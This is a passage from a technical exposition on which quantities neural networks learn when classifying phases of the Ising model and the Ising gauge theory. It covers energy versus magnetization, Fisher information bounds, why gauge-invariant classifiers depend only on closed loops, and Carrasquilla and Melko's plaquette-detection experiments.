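Z(K) = 2 exp(4K) + 12 + 2 exp(−4K),

which is 121.2 for the ordered class and 16.3 for the disordered one. A fully aligned configuration has energy −4, so its probability is 54.6/121.2 = 0.450 in the ordered class and 1.49/16.3 = 0.091 in the disordered one. The best prediction for it is 0.450/(0.450 + 0.091), or about 0.83. The same calculation gives the other rows.

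| Configuration | How many | Energy | Size of m | Probability of "ordered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four spins agree | 2 | −4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One spin differs from the rest | 8 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.12 |
| Two neighbours up, two down | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Up and down alternate | 2 | +4 | 0 | 0.004 |

The second and third rows have different magnetizations but the same energy, and they get the same prediction. The third and fourth rows both have m = 0, yet their predictions differ by a factor of about 30.

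A classifier that could use only |m| would have to give the same output for all six configurations with m = 0, and the best such output is 0.09. Its cross-entropy would be 0.403, compared with 0.399 for the optimal classifier. Its accuracy would be the same 86%, because both classifiers label only the aligned configurations "ordered". The optimal classifier is a function of the energy, but on such a small ring a network would gain almost nothing by learning it instead of the best function of |m|.

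### Dense networks follow m, convolutional networks follow the energy

A trained network can be much less accurate than the best possible method. In *Phase transition encoded in neural network*, Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya (2018) trained networks to identify which of 20 inverse temperatures, from K = 0.05 to K = 1, a 16-by-16 Ising configuration came from. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The best possible method picks the temperature most likely to produce the observed energy, and they calculated that it would be right only 40.1% of the time, because the energies at neighbouring temperatures overlap on such a small lattice.

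They compared two designs:

- A dense network, in which every hidden unit receives every spin, reached 16.8%. In a version with three hidden units, two of the units' total inputs rose or fell linearly with m and the third was roughly constant.
- A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the lattice, reached 35.9%. The values entering its last layer were linear in the energy.

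Kashiwa and colleagues explain the gap by how the magnetization and the energy vary with temperature. The magnetization changes little except near the transition, so the dense network could distinguish high temperatures from low ones but not one high temperature from another. The energy keeps changing across the whole temperature range.

A network's architecture affects which quantities it can easily compute. For two spins, s₁s₂ = |s₁ + s₂| − 1, so a non-linear unit that compares two neighbours can compute their product. A convolutional network can reuse a few such units across the lattice. A dense network with one hidden layer would need separate units for each of the 512 bonds on a 16-by-16 lattice, and it would have to learn from the data which spins are neighbours. Computing the magnetization only requires weights whose average is slightly above or below zero.

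Mills and Tamblyn (2017), in *Deep neural networks for direct, featureless learning through observation*, trained a convolutional network to predict the energy of 8-by-8 Ising configurations, and it succeeded using a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible ones. This shows that a convolutional network can readily represent the energy when trained to predict it, but not that a network trained on phase labels would learn the energy instead of the order parameter.

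Kashiwa and colleagues were trying to explain a puzzling result from *Detection of phase transition via convolutional neural network* (2016), in which Tanaka and Tomiya trained a network with only temperatures as labels and found that its weights revealed the critical temperature. The explanation is that a network that follows m can barely distinguish one cold temperature from another, or one hot temperature from another. It therefore estimates temperature poorly, and its output weights jump at the transition. The convolutional network estimated temperature better, and its weights varied smoothly. They closely matched curves calculated from the exact free energy, and the transition showed up only in their second derivative.

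### Classifiers trained on phase labels

Suchsland and Wessel tested which quantity a convolutional classifier used by comparing its accuracy with that of simple thresholds. For each of many trial temperatures T*, they labelled Ising configurations by whether their temperature was above or below T* and trained the network on those labels. If the network relies on one quantity, its accuracy should vary with T* in the same way as the accuracy of a threshold on that quantity.

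The network's accuracy closely matched that of the energy threshold over the whole temperature range. The magnetization threshold did about as well below T_c but worse above it. This is fairly good evidence that the network used the energy, but it is indirect, because another quantity with a similar temperature dependence would give a similar accuracy curve.

The match broke down once the data included cold configurations stuck with domain walls. At low T*, the network now did better than either the energy or the magnetization threshold. A cold 32-by-32 lattice with two straight walls has an energy per site of −1.875J, above the equilibrium average of about −1.95J at T = 1.5J. An energy threshold for T* = 1.5J therefore classifies it as hot, as does a magnetization threshold.

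The network's 2-by-2 filters show how it could avoid this error. Some averaged the spins in a patch, and others responded to boundaries between up and down regions. A hidden unit that favoured the ordered phase added the local averages and subtracted the boundary responses, so it could respond to large regions of either sign even when their magnetizations cancelled across the lattice.

With the labels divided at the true T_c, this network reached 99% accuracy on data that included walls. Its decisions changed at an energy per site of about −1.4J. This is close to the exact energy at the critical temperature, −√2J ≈ −1.414J per site, which is where a classifier based on energy should switch between phases.

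Manning-Coe and colleagues tested whether the way a network trains changes the quantity it learns. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and only much later begins to classify new data correctly. They trained convolutional networks on 300 Ising snapshots and made some of them grok by starting from larger weights. The final layer tracked the energy whether the network grokked or learned steadily.

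However, the experiment included ordered snapshots with unusually low magnetization to favour the energy, since these can be classified correctly from their energy but not from their magnetization. It is therefore only weak evidence that networks tend to learn the energy when the data do not favour it.

### The best classifier can miss the transition

A classifier that is better at its task is not always better at locating the phase transition. Arnold and Schäfer calculated the best possible predictions for a 60-by-60 Ising lattice with one training temperature near zero and the other at 10J. The average prediction changed fastest far below the true critical temperature, and this error grew with lattice size.

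This happens because at a temperature near zero every training configuration is perfectly aligned. A configuration with even one flipped spin can only have come from the hot class, so the best prediction for it is "disordered". The average prediction at an intermediate temperature therefore follows the probability that the whole lattice is aligned. One flipped spin costs an energy of 8J, so this probability is roughly

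exp(−N exp(−8J/T)),

which drops around T = 8J/ln N. For 3,600 spins that is about 0.98J, less than half of T_c, and it moves towards zero as N grows.

Carrasquilla and Melko nevertheless located the transition correctly with a similar method. Arnold and Schäfer attribute this to that network's small size and its penalty on large weights. In their tests, small networks, early stopping and weight penalties all gave estimates near T_c. As they relaxed these restrictions, the estimates moved towards the optimum and away from T_c. The gap between training and test loss vanishes with enough data, so this shift was not ordinary overfitting. Their networks received the energy as input, so these tests don't show whether a large network given raw spins would find the energy by itself.

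The choice of training temperatures also matters. In *Machine learning phase transitions*, Arnold, Lörch and colleagues (2023) used training temperatures that covered both phases up to T_c, and the best classifier's output then changed fastest close to the transition. But this requires knowing T_c in advance.

The same work explains more generally what these methods respond to. The Fisher information measures how sensitive the probabilities of configurations are to a small change in temperature. It is the average of (∂ ln P(S|T)/∂T)², where P(S|T) is the Boltzmann probability of S. Differentiating the Boltzmann formula gives

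∂ ln P(S|T)/∂T = (E − ⟨E⟩)/T²,

where E is now in the same units as T and ⟨E⟩ is its average. The Fisher information F is therefore the variance of the energy divided by T⁴, which equals the heat capacity divided by T².

Now take any classifier with output y, whatever it computes. The slope of its average output is

d⟨y⟩/dT = cov(y, E)/T²,

where cov is the covariance. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the slope is at most the standard deviation of y times √F. It reaches this limit only if y is linear in the energy at that temperature. Arnold, Lörch and colleagues derive similar limits for two other ways of locating a transition with a trained network.

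These methods should therefore work well where the heat capacity peaks at the transition, as in the Ising model. In the XY model, whose spins are arrows that can point in any direction in a plane, the transition is at about 0.893J, but Suchsland and Wessel put the heat capacity peak near 1.1J. Several groups had found that networks trained on this model placed the transition near that peak, and the link to Fisher information explains why.

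### Where the argument stops

The derivation assumes that only temperature varies. *Mapping out phase diagrams with generative classifiers* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) treats the case of several control parameters, where the sufficient statistic contains one sum for each. Its example is an Ising model with separate horizontal and vertical couplings. A classifier then needs both the average product of horizontal neighbours and the average product of vertical neighbours, not just their total. If each row is aligned but successive rows alternate, these averages are +1 and −1. Their total is zero, which is also the expected total for random spins, even though this configuration is perfectly ordered. If an external magnetic field varies between samples, the magnetization also becomes part of the sufficient statistic.

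The samples must also come from equilibrium. A cold lattice with two domain walls can have the same energy as a warmer lattice with scattered flipped spins, and in equilibrium at any one temperature, configurations of equal energy are equally likely. A simulation that gets stuck produces far too many configurations with domain walls, so their shape gives information about the temperature that the energy does not. This is why Suchsland and Wessel's network could do better than an energy threshold.

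A snapshot of a quantum system may not contain enough information to calculate its energy. For example, a quantum magnet in a transverse field has one energy term that depends on the spins' vertical components and another that depends on their horizontal components. Measuring every spin along one direction doesn't give enough information to calculate both terms. The best classifier still depends on the probabilities of the measured outcomes, but those probabilities need not be a function of any energy, and they change with the direction of measurement. Arnold, Lörch and colleagues recommend choosing a measurement whose Fisher information is close to the maximum over all possible measurements.

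Finally, the energy is a sufficient statistic only for the Hamiltonian that produced the data, so the derivation doesn't apply when a trained network is used on data from a different Hamiltonian. Arnold and Schäfer leave open whether their optimal predictions can explain why such transfers often succeed.

An energy threshold should transfer between lattices less well than a magnetization threshold, because the energy at the transition differs from lattice to lattice. At the critical temperature, the average product of two neighbouring spins is slightly lower on the triangular lattice than on the square one, and it is only about 0.33 on the cubic lattice. In the exact solution for an infinite triangular lattice, this average equals the square lattice's critical value at a temperature of about 3.59J, so a threshold learned on the square lattice would put the transition about 1.4% too low. The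 error would be much larger on the cubic lattice. Carrasquilla and Melko's dense network put the triangular lattice's transition only 0.14% too low, which fits a magnetization threshold better, although finite-size effects make the comparison rough.

The magnetization transfers better than the energy. On any large lattice, spin-flip symmetry keeps m at zero throughout the disordered phase, so |m| always begins its steep rise at the transition, while no symmetry fixes the energy's value there.

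## Why must a correct classifier of gauge fields depend on closed loops alone?

A classifier of Ising configurations can do well using the magnetization, the energy or a mixture of the two. The choice is narrower for gauge fields because the best possible classifier gives the same answer for every configuration in a gauge orbit, and any function with that property depends on the links only through their products around closed loops.

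### The best prediction is constant on each gauge orbit

As in the Ising model, the best prediction for a configuration S depends only on how probable S is in the ordered class and in the disordered class. The energy of a gauge theory depends only on plaquettes, so S and any gauge-transformed copy of it are equally probable at every temperature, and therefore in each class. The best prediction is then the same for S and its copy.

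A trained network rarely reaches this optimum, but we can compare any classifier with a version of itself averaged over gauge orbits. The averaged classifier gives every member of an orbit the mean of the original classifier's probabilities for that orbit. Suppose an orbit has two members, both labelled "ordered", and a network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 of being ordered. Its average loss is (−ln 0.9 − ln 0.5)/2, or 0.399. The averaged classifier outputs 0.7 for both, and its loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. If both members were labelled "disordered", averaging would lower the loss from 1.498 to 1.204.

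Averaging a classifier's output P over each orbit never raises the expected cross-entropy. The losses −ln P and −ln(1 − P) are convex functions of P, so the loss at the mean of several probabilities is at most the mean of their losses (Jensen's inequality). This applies to the expected loss on each orbit because its members are equally probable and equally likely to carry the label "ordered". The averaged classifier has a strictly lower expected cross-entropy unless the original already gave all members of each orbit the same probability.

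*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) makes the same point in statistical terms. The variance of a function's output is the variance of its orbit average plus the average variance within an orbit. For gauge fields, the variance within orbits is noise, because a configuration's position in its orbit contains no information about the label. Beck and Ochs (2025), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, extend the analysis to data that cover orbits unevenly by weighting each member of an orbit by how often it occurs.

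Convexity matters here because accuracy, which is not a convex function of P, can fall when a classifier is averaged over each orbit. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) gives a counterexample in which a classifier is barely right on most of each orbit and badly wrong on the rest. For instance, a network might give nine of ten ordered configurations from one orbit a probability of 0.51 of being ordered, and the tenth a probability of 0.01. It classifies nine correctly, while the averaged classifier outputs 0.46 for all ten and gets every one wrong, even though its cross-entropy is lower (0.78 instead of 1.07).

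Averaging a flawed network can therefore reduce its accuracy. But a classifier that outputs "ordered" whenever the best prediction exceeds one half is gauge-invariant, and no classifier is more accurate.

### Only closed loops survive in the Ising gauge theory

The Boolean Fourier expansion that Cybiński and colleagues used for patches of spins also works for links. Mathematicians call it the Walsh expansion as well. It writes any function of n links, each +1 or −1, as

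f(σ) = Σ c_A σ_A,

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets A of links and σ_A is the product of the links in A. For the empty set, σ_A is 1. The coefficients are unique, because c_A has to equal the average of f(σ)σ_A over all 2ⁿ configurations.

A gauge flip at a site reverses every link that meets there. It changes the sign of σ_A exactly when A contains an odd number of those links. If f is gauge-invariant, the flip can't change its coefficients, so any term that changes sign must satisfy c_A = −c_A, which makes c_A zero. The remaining terms are those whose sets have an even number of links at every site.

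Every such set is a union of closed loops. To trace one, we start on any link in the set and walk along unused links. Whenever we enter a site other than the starting one, we can leave by another unused link, because the number of links there is even. The walk can therefore end only where it began. Removing this loop leaves a smaller set that still has an even number of links at every site, so we can repeat the walk until no links remain.

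A single square with corners A, B, C and D shows this in full. It has four links and therefore 16 products.

| Type of product | How many | Example | Does a flip at A reverse the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | no |
| One link | 4 | AB | yes |
| Two adjacent links | 4 | AB·BC | yes |
| Two opposite links | 2 | AB·CD | yes |
| Three links | 4 | AB·BC·CD | yes |
| All four links | 1 | AB·BC·CD·DA | no |

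For every other product of one, two or three links, a flip at some corner does the same. Only two terms remain, so every gauge-invariant function of the square has the form

f = c₀ + c₁W,

where W is the plaquette, the product of all four links.

Suppose the ordered class consists of squares at zero temperature, where W is always +1, and the disordered class consists of squares at T = J, where W is +1 with probability 0.881. If the two classes are equally common, the best prediction of the probability P that a square belongs to the ordered class is 1/(1 + 0.881), or 0.532, when W is +1, and zero when W is −1. The formula P = 0.266 + 0.266W gives both values.

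Orbit averaging removes every term in the expansion whose sign some gauge flip reverses and keeps the rest. For example, the function 0.5 + 0.1·AB + 0.3W becomes 0.5 + 0.3W.

Casini, Huerta and Rosabal (2013), in *Remarks on entanglement entropy for gauge fields*, reach the same conclusion for commutative gauge groups in general. Only products of link variables along closed lines are gauge-invariant, and combinations of these products generate all gauge-invariant functions.

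### How many independent loops there are

A periodic L-by-L lattice has L² sites and 2L² links. Each gauge orbit contains 2^(L²−1) configurations, so the number of orbits is

2^(2L²) / 2^(L²−1) = 2^(L²+1).

Identifying an orbit therefore takes L² + 1 independent signs. The lattice has L² plaquettes, but their product is always 1 because each link belongs to two of them, so only L² − 1 are independent. The other two signs come from one loop that winds around the lattice horizontally and one that winds vertically. Every other closed loop is a product of some of these plaquettes and winding loops.

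On a 16-by-16 lattice, the 512 links thus reduce to 257 signs, one for each of 255 plaquettes and two winding loops. The Walsh expansion shrinks from 2⁵¹² terms to 2²⁵⁷, one for each orbit.

In general, the number of independent loops on a connected lattice is the number of links minus the number of sites, plus one. *Two-dimensional quantum Yang-Mills theory and the Makeenko-Migdal equations* (Lévy, 2019) derives this count for lattices drawn on surfaces. A periodic cubic lattice has 3L³ links and L³ sites, which gives 2L³ + 1 independent signs. It has 3L³ plaquettes, which is more than this count, so they can't all be independent. For example, the six faces of each small cube multiply to 1 because every edge belongs to two faces. After all such relations are counted, 2L³ − 2 plaquettes and three winding loops are independent.

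### The same result for matrices

Links in SU(2) gauge theory are matrices with continuously varying entries, so an expansion in signs no longer works. A neural network with the usual activation functions is a continuous function of those entries, and so is its orbit average. We therefore need a description of all continuous gauge-invariant functions.

Lévy (2004), in *Wilson loops in the light of spin networks*, states the theorem that Wilson loops on a lattice of any shape generate an algebra that is dense in the continuous gauge-invariant functions. A polynomial in Wilson loops can therefore approximate any such function to within any chosen error, on all configurations at once. The theorem covers gauge groups that are products of unitary, special unitary, orthogonal, special orthogonal and symplectic groups. Sengupta had proved it for unitary, symplectic and odd-dimensional orthogonal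 groups, and Lévy's version adds the even-dimensional orthogonal ones.

The proof first considers all the loops that start and end at one chosen site. Suppose two configurations have the same matrix product around every such loop. At each other site, the mismatch between the two configurations' products along a path to the chosen site defines a matrix Ω. This matrix doesn't depend on the path, because any two paths together form a loop. Applying these Ω's as a gauge transformation turns one configuration into the other.

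The loops through one site therefore determine every gauge-invariant quantity. The only remaining gauge freedom is the choice of a single matrix Ω at that site, which changes each loop's matrix g to ΩgΩ†.

The next step is to find the functions of several matrices that stay the same when one Ω transforms all of them in this way. The Peter–Weyl theorem, which extends Fourier analysis to compact groups, approximates any continuous function of the matrices by sums of simpler ones. Averaging these over Ω gives functions known as spin networks, which Lévy reduces to traces of the form

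tr[(g₁ ⊗ g₂ ⊗ … ⊗ gₖ) I].

The symbol ⊗ combines the matrices into one large matrix, and any of them may appear several times or as an inverse. The matrix I is fixed and commutes with the action of the group.

For unitary and special unitary groups, Schur–Weyl duality implies that I is a combination of permutations of the factors. Each permutation turns the trace into a product of Wilson loops. With two matrices g and h, leaving the factors in place gives tr(g)tr(h), and swapping them gives tr(gh). The trace tr(gh) is a single Wilson loop, because going around one loop and then another from the same site makes a longer loop.

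Two configurations with the same values for all Wilson loops therefore lie in the same orbit. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, an algebra of continuous functions on a compact space can approximate every continuous function on that space if it distinguishes every pair of points. Sums and products of Wilson loops can thus approximate any continuous gauge-invariant function of the fields on the whole lattice. Compactness is necessary, and *Complexification of Gauge Theories* notes that Wilson loops may fail to separate all orbits when the group isn't compact.

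The theorem does not hold for every group on Lévy's list. Lévy derives the result for SO(n) from the one for O(n) by assuming that both groups allow the same matrices I, which is false when n is even. Weidner's *Pseudocharacters of Classical Groups* (2018) gives a counterexample in six dimensions, divided into three planes. One matrix rotates the first two planes by 90 degrees, and the other rotates the last two. Reflecting both matrices gives a new pair. Every product of the original matrices is conjugate to the corresponding product of the reflected ones, so all Wilson loops agree, but no single rotation turns one pair into the other. Distinguishing the two pairs requires another invariant, based on the Pfaffian (a square root of the determinant of an antisymmetric matrix).

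*Acceptable compact Lie groups* (Yu, 2018) classifies the groups in which finite sets of matrices can produce such counterexamples. These groups include SO(2n) for all n ≥ 3 but not SU(n), so the result for SU(2) still holds. The result for the Ising gauge theory also holds, because its group, {+1, −1}, is O(1).

For matrices, knowing the trace of each independent loop isn't enough. Suppose two loops through the same site have the matrices g = iσ₃ and h = iσ₃. Both traces are zero, and tr(gh) is −2. If h is iσ₁ instead, both traces are still zero, but tr(gh) is 0. Lévy's 2019 notes explain this in terms of rotations, where the separate traces give the angles and only products of loops give the relative orientation of the axes. A finite number of loops is still enough on a finite lattice, because the algebra of SU(N) loops is finitely generated, as *The Wilson-loop formulation of Yang-Mills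 at finite mode truncation* (2026) notes.

### Why single links contain no signal

Elitzur's theorem, which rules out a magnetization of the links, has a short proof in the two-dimensional Ising gauge theory. In a weak field h that favours +1, pair each configuration with the one that a gauge flip at one end of a given link produces. The link has opposite values in the two configurations, and their energies differ by at most 8h. Their probabilities p and p′ therefore satisfy

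|p − p′| / (p + p′) ≤ tanh(4h/T).

Summing over all pairs gives the same limit for the size of the link's average. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the lattice, and it vanishes as h goes to zero. At h = 0.01T, for example, the average can't exceed 0.04.

Training data normally come from simulations without such a field. In that case p equals p′, and the average of a link is exactly zero at every temperature. The same pairing shows that the product of any set of links that isn't a union of closed loops also averages to zero. For continuous groups, Lévy notes that the matrix product along any path that isn't a loop is uniformly distributed over the group.

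If a set of links contains no closed loop, their signs are therefore independent and equally likely to be positive or negative at every temperature. Three sides of a square show all eight patterns of signs equally often, so a network that receives only those three links can do no better than guess. With the fourth link, the network can compute the plaquette, whose distribution differs between the classes.

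A single linear unit does little better, even with the whole lattice as input. Its weighted sum Σ wⱼσⱼ has mean zero and variance Σ wⱼ² in both classes, because each link averages to zero and so does the product of any two different links. On a 16-by-16 lattice, the two classes first differ in the averages of products of four links. A useful network therefore has to combine links non-linearly in the right groups of four, which makes it less surprising that Carrasquilla and Melko's dense network failed on this model.

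### What the argument leaves open

The argument concerns the best classifier's output on configurations that can occur in the data. Beck and Ochs point out that the labels need to respect a symmetry only on inputs that occur, because other inputs don't affect the loss.

On a single square, a gauge transformation can always set AB, BC and DA to +1, after which CD equals the plaquette W. If a researcher stored only configurations in this gauge-fixed form, a classifier that read only CD would do as well as any other. But it would not be gauge-invariant, because a flip at C reverses CD and leaves W unchanged.

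A simulation can produce a similar bias by accident. Suppose a cold Metropolis run starts with every link at +1 and changes one link at a time. A gauge flip takes four such changes and passes through configurations whose energy is 4J higher, so it rarely happens. The cold configurations then consist mostly of +1 links and the warm ones don't, so a classifier can separate them by the average link value. Applying a random gauge transformation to each stored configuration removes this clue.

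Even with unbiased data, a training set contains very few members of any gauge orbit. The argument applies to the minimum of the expected loss, and a network can be accurate on its test data without being gauge-invariant everywhere.

The hidden units of a correct classifier don't have to be gauge-invariant either. Let s be the sum of the four links of a square, which can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. Four rectified units are enough to compute the plaquette from s:

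W = 1 − max(0, s + 4) + 2 max(0, s + 2) − 2 max(0, s) + 2 max(0, s − 2).

If all four links are +1, then s = 4 and the units output 8, 6, 4 and 2. A gauge flip at one corner changes s to 0, and the units then output 4, 2, 0 and 0. Every unit's output changes, but W is still 1. Inspecting the units one by one would reveal only functions of the sum of the links, which is not gauge invariant.

Gauge invariance also doesn't determine which loops a classifier uses. In SU(2) theory, the sum of plaquettes and the average Polyakov loop are both gauge-invariant. The sum of plaquettes is the sufficient statistic for β, and the Polyakov loop is the order parameter. The one a network uses depends on the data, architecture and training.

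Global symmetries need a separate argument. A classifier that reads only one plaquette, in a corner of the lattice, is gauge-invariant but not translation-invariant. Similarly, the Polyakov loop is gauge-invariant but changes sign under a centre transformation. If the data are centre-symmetric, averaging over centre transformations as well shows that the best prediction stays the same when every Polyakov loop changes sign. But a simulation deep in the deconfined phase may keep one sign throughout, and a classifier trained on its configurations need not treat both signs alike.

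### Different loops can carry the same information

Two neighbouring plaquettes W₁ and W₂ share a link, and the loop around both of them is W₁₂ = W₁W₂. Any two of these three signs determine the third. Suppose that a classifier has to check whether both plaquettes are +1. It can compute

(1 + W₁)(1 + W₂)/4 or (1 + W₁)(1 + W₁₂)/4.

Both expressions equal (1 + W₁ + W₂ + W₁₂)/4, because W₁² = 1. They are the same function of the links, though one uses two small loops and the other a small loop and a larger one.

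The number of alternatives grows quickly. Four plaquettes in a 2-by-2 block have 15 non-trivial products, and 840 different sets of four of these products determine all the rest. For a whole lattice, one can build a set of loops from a maximal tree, which is a set of links that reaches every site without closing a loop. Adding any one of the remaining links to the tree closes exactly one loop. On the periodic 16-by-16 lattice, a tree has 255 links, and the other 257 links give 257 independent loops. A different tree gives different loops with the same information. Casini and colleagues use such trees, drawn on the boundary of a region, as partial gauge fixings.

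These sets can have quite different statistics. For four plaquettes in a row, one network might have units that track each plaquette, and another might have units that track the rectangles made of the first one, two, three and four plaquettes. At T = J on a large lattice, every plaquette averages 0.76, while the averages of the rectangles fall from 0.76 to 0.34. The plaquettes fluctuate independently, but the rectangles are correlated because they overlap. Yet the signs in either set can be recovered by multiplying signs from the other, and the two networks could give identical predictions for every configuration.

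For SU(2), the relations between loops involve sums as well as products. Any two SU(2) matrices satisfy

tr(g) tr(h) = tr(gh) + tr(gh⁻¹).

For SU(2), the product of two Wilson loops through the same site is the sum of two longer ones. This is one of the Mandelstam identities, which *The Wilson-loop formulation of Yang-Mills at finite mode truncation* describes as the relations that Wilson loops satisfy within their algebra. Loll, in *Non-perturbative solutions for lattice quantum gravity*, calls the traces of SU(2) loops an overcomplete set for this reason, and mentions various strategies for dealing with the redundancy. A formula with two short loops and a formula with two long ones can thus describe the same classifier, so two networks may compute the same function even if the formulas recovered from them differ.

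## What does a network trained on the Ising gauge theory detect?

Gauge symmetry restricts the best classifier to closed loops, but these could be single plaquettes, large loops or loops that wind around the lattice. Carrasquilla and Melko trained networks on the two-dimensional Ising gauge theory to distinguish zero-temperature configurations, where every plaquette is +1, from infinite-temperature configurations, where each link is +1 or −1 at random. They then altered the test configurations to find out which loops affected the classification.

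Their dense network, which had worked well on the Ising model, classified no more than 50% of new configurations correctly, the same as guessing. They attributed this to overfitting.

The same kind of network did much better on square ice, another model with spins on the links of a square lattice and no magnetization. Its energy is lowest when two of the four spins around each site are +1 and two are −1. A dense network with 100 hidden units distinguished these states from high-temperature ones with 99% accuracy.

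The difference probably arises because the ice rule is detectable in pairs of spins, while the classes in the gauge theory first differ in products of four links. When four spins sum to zero, the square of their sum is also zero, so the products of the six pairs average −1/3, compared with zero in a hot configuration. In the gauge theory, 512 links give about 2.8 billion sets of four, of which only 256 are plaquettes.

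Training a convolutional network involves searching far fewer combinations of links. Carrasquilla and Melko used 64 filters, each covering a 2-by-2 patch of horizontal links and the matching patch of vertical links. There are 70 ways to choose four of these eight links, and only one forms a closed loop. The filter outputs passed through rectified units to a fully connected layer of 64 more rectified units, and then to two outputs. This network classified all 10,000 test configurations correctly.

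### Two altered test sets

For the first test, Carrasquilla and Melko flipped regularly spaced links in the zero-temperature configurations, one for every two plaquettes or one for every eight. This only swaps the labels +1 and −1 on those links, so the topological order survives. The configurations still fall into four groups, which differ only in their winding loops. But each flipped link changes the sign of the two plaquettes beside it. A plaquette is broken if it is −1. If no two flipped links share a plaquette, the denser pattern breaks all 256 plaquettes and the sparser one breaks 64.

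Accuracy fell to 50% with the denser pattern and 55% with the sparser one, because the network classified most of the altered configurations as hot. If half the test set was hot and the network still classified that half correctly, it classified all of the densely altered configurations as hot and about nine in ten of the sparsely altered ones.

The second test did the reverse, keeping most plaquettes intact and disrupting the large-scale structure. That structure is visible if one draws a short line across every −1 link. At zero temperature an even number of these lines cross the sides of each plaquette, so they join into closed curves that can extend across the lattice. Carrasquilla and Melko cut zero-temperature configurations into four pieces, exchanged pieces between configurations and stitched them together. The curves no longer matched at the seams, and a Wilson loop that crossed a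 seam was no longer certain to be +1. The network still classified these configurations as cold, with high confidence.

Counting broken plaquettes makes the two tests comparable. If the four pieces were 8-by-8 squares, 60 plaquettes straddled a seam. Each of these plaquettes combined links from unrelated configurations, so about half were broken.

| Test configurations | Broken plaquettes (of 256) | Average plaquette | Network's classification |
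|---|---|---|---|
| Zero temperature | 0 | 1 | cold |
| Cut and stitched | about 30 | about 0.77 | cold |
| One flip per eight plaquettes | 64 | 0.5 | mostly hot |
| Infinite temperature | about 128 | about 0 | hot |
| One flip per two plaquettes | 256 | −1 | hot |

A single threshold on the average plaquette, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.77, would reproduce the whole table. A classifier based on loops that span much of the lattice would not reproduce it, because such loops are −1 about half the time in the stitched configurations. Winding loops could not have separated the classes on their own, since each is +1 and −1 equally often in both.

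Carrasquilla and Melko conclude that the network uses only local constraints. Their tests provide evidence that it doesn't use large loops, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use loops around a few plaquettes. The stitched configurations have broken plaquettes along a few lines, leaving large intact areas, while the regular flips leave hardly any. A network that detected intact blocks of 3-by-3 plaquettes, for example, would have produced much the same results.

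### A model that checks every plaquette

Carrasquilla and Melko also designed a smaller convolutional network by hand, as they had for the Ising model. It has 16 filters, one for each pattern of signs that the four links of a plaquette can take. Each filter covers eight links. Its weights are +1 or −1 on the plaquette's four links, matching its pattern, and 0 on the other four. The bias is −(2 + δ), with δ small and positive.

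If the links match the pattern exactly, the weighted sum is 4 and the total input is 2 − δ, so the unit switches on. If one link differs, the sum drops to 2 and the total input to −δ, so the unit stays off. Exactly one of the 16 units is therefore on for each plaquette. Eight of the patterns belong to intact plaquettes and eight to broken ones.

The zero-temperature output adds 1 for every intact plaquette and subtracts L² − L + 1 for every broken one, where L is the side of the lattice. It switches on if the total is positive. For L = 16 the penalty is 241, which gives these totals:

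- No broken plaquettes: 256, so the output is on.
- One broken plaquette: 255 − 241 = 14, so the output would still be on.
- Two broken plaquettes: 254 − 482 = −228, so the output is off.

The middle case never occurs on a periodic lattice, because the product of all the plaquettes is 1, so the number of broken ones is even. The model classified every test configuration correctly. It can fail only if an infinite-temperature configuration has no broken plaquettes, which has probability 2⁻²⁵⁵. A network with the same layout but rectified units also reached 100% accuracy when Carrasquilla and Melko trained it from random weights.

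So plaquettes are enough for this task, and the model needs no information about topological order. It gives the same answer in all four zero-temperature gauge orbits. But it is much stricter than the trained 64-filter network. A stitched configuration with 30 broken plaquettes would fail the model's check, but the trained network classified such configurations as cold. The trained network's output seems to depend on how many plaquettes are intact, not on whether all of them are.

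### Why plaquettes and not larger loops?

A large loop distinguishes these two classes as well as a small one. At zero temperature, the product of the links around any loop that can shrink to a point is +1, and at infinite temperature it is +1 half the time. The bias toward plaquettes must therefore come from the network. One filter covers a whole plaquette, but later layers would have to combine the outputs of many filters to multiply the 16 links of a 4-by-4 loop.

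Once the colder class has a temperature above zero, the loops themselves differ in how much they reveal. A plaquette has relative probability exp(J/T) of being +1 and exp(−J/T) of being −1, so its average is

⟨W⟩ = (exp(J/T) − exp(−J/T)) / (exp(J/T) + exp(−J/T)) = tanh(J/T).

Under the area law, the average of a 4-by-4 loop is the single-plaquette average raised to the power 16. At T = J, the loop average is 0.013, compared with 0.76 for a single plaquette.

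Suppose a classifier has to distinguish configurations at T = J from those at infinite temperature on a 16-by-16 lattice, and averages a loop over all 256 positions. At infinite temperature, this average scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 1/16, whether the loop is a single plaquette or 4-by-4. At T = J, the plaquette's average is 0.76, which is 12 times the scatter, so a single configuration is enough to tell the classes apart. The 4-by-4 loop's average is only a fifth of the scatter, so a classifier that used it would do little better than guess.

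### There is no transition to find in two dimensions

The formula for the average loop also shows why the two-dimensional theory has no phase transition at a finite temperature. The function tanh(J/T) is smooth for all T above zero. The heat capacity per plaquette, (J/T)²/cosh²(J/T), has a rounded maximum of 0.44 at T = 0.83J and doesn't grow sharper on larger lattices.

A finite lattice does have a crossover. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) defines it as the temperature at which the first broken plaquette appears. A plaquette is broken with probability 1/(1 + exp(2J/T)), so a lattice of side L has about one broken plaquette when

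T ≈ 2J / ln(L²).

The crossover temperature is 0.36J for L = 16 and 0.14J for L = 1,000, and it tends to zero as the lattice grows. The heat capacity still peaks at 0.83J, so its peak doesn't mark the crossover. Arnold and Schäfer note that methods that look for a change in a network's output ultimately measure changes in the probability distribution of the data. That distribution can change quickly at a crossover as well as at a transition.

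A classifier trained at zero and infinite temperature can still appear to locate a transition. On a 16-by-16 lattice, the hand-built model's average output would fall to one half at a temperature of about 0.38J, where half the configurations have no broken plaquettes. A network with a threshold on the average plaquette between 0.5 and 0.77 would switch at a temperature between 1.0J and 1.8J. Both networks would be 100% accurate on the original test set, but no phase transition occurs at either temperature.

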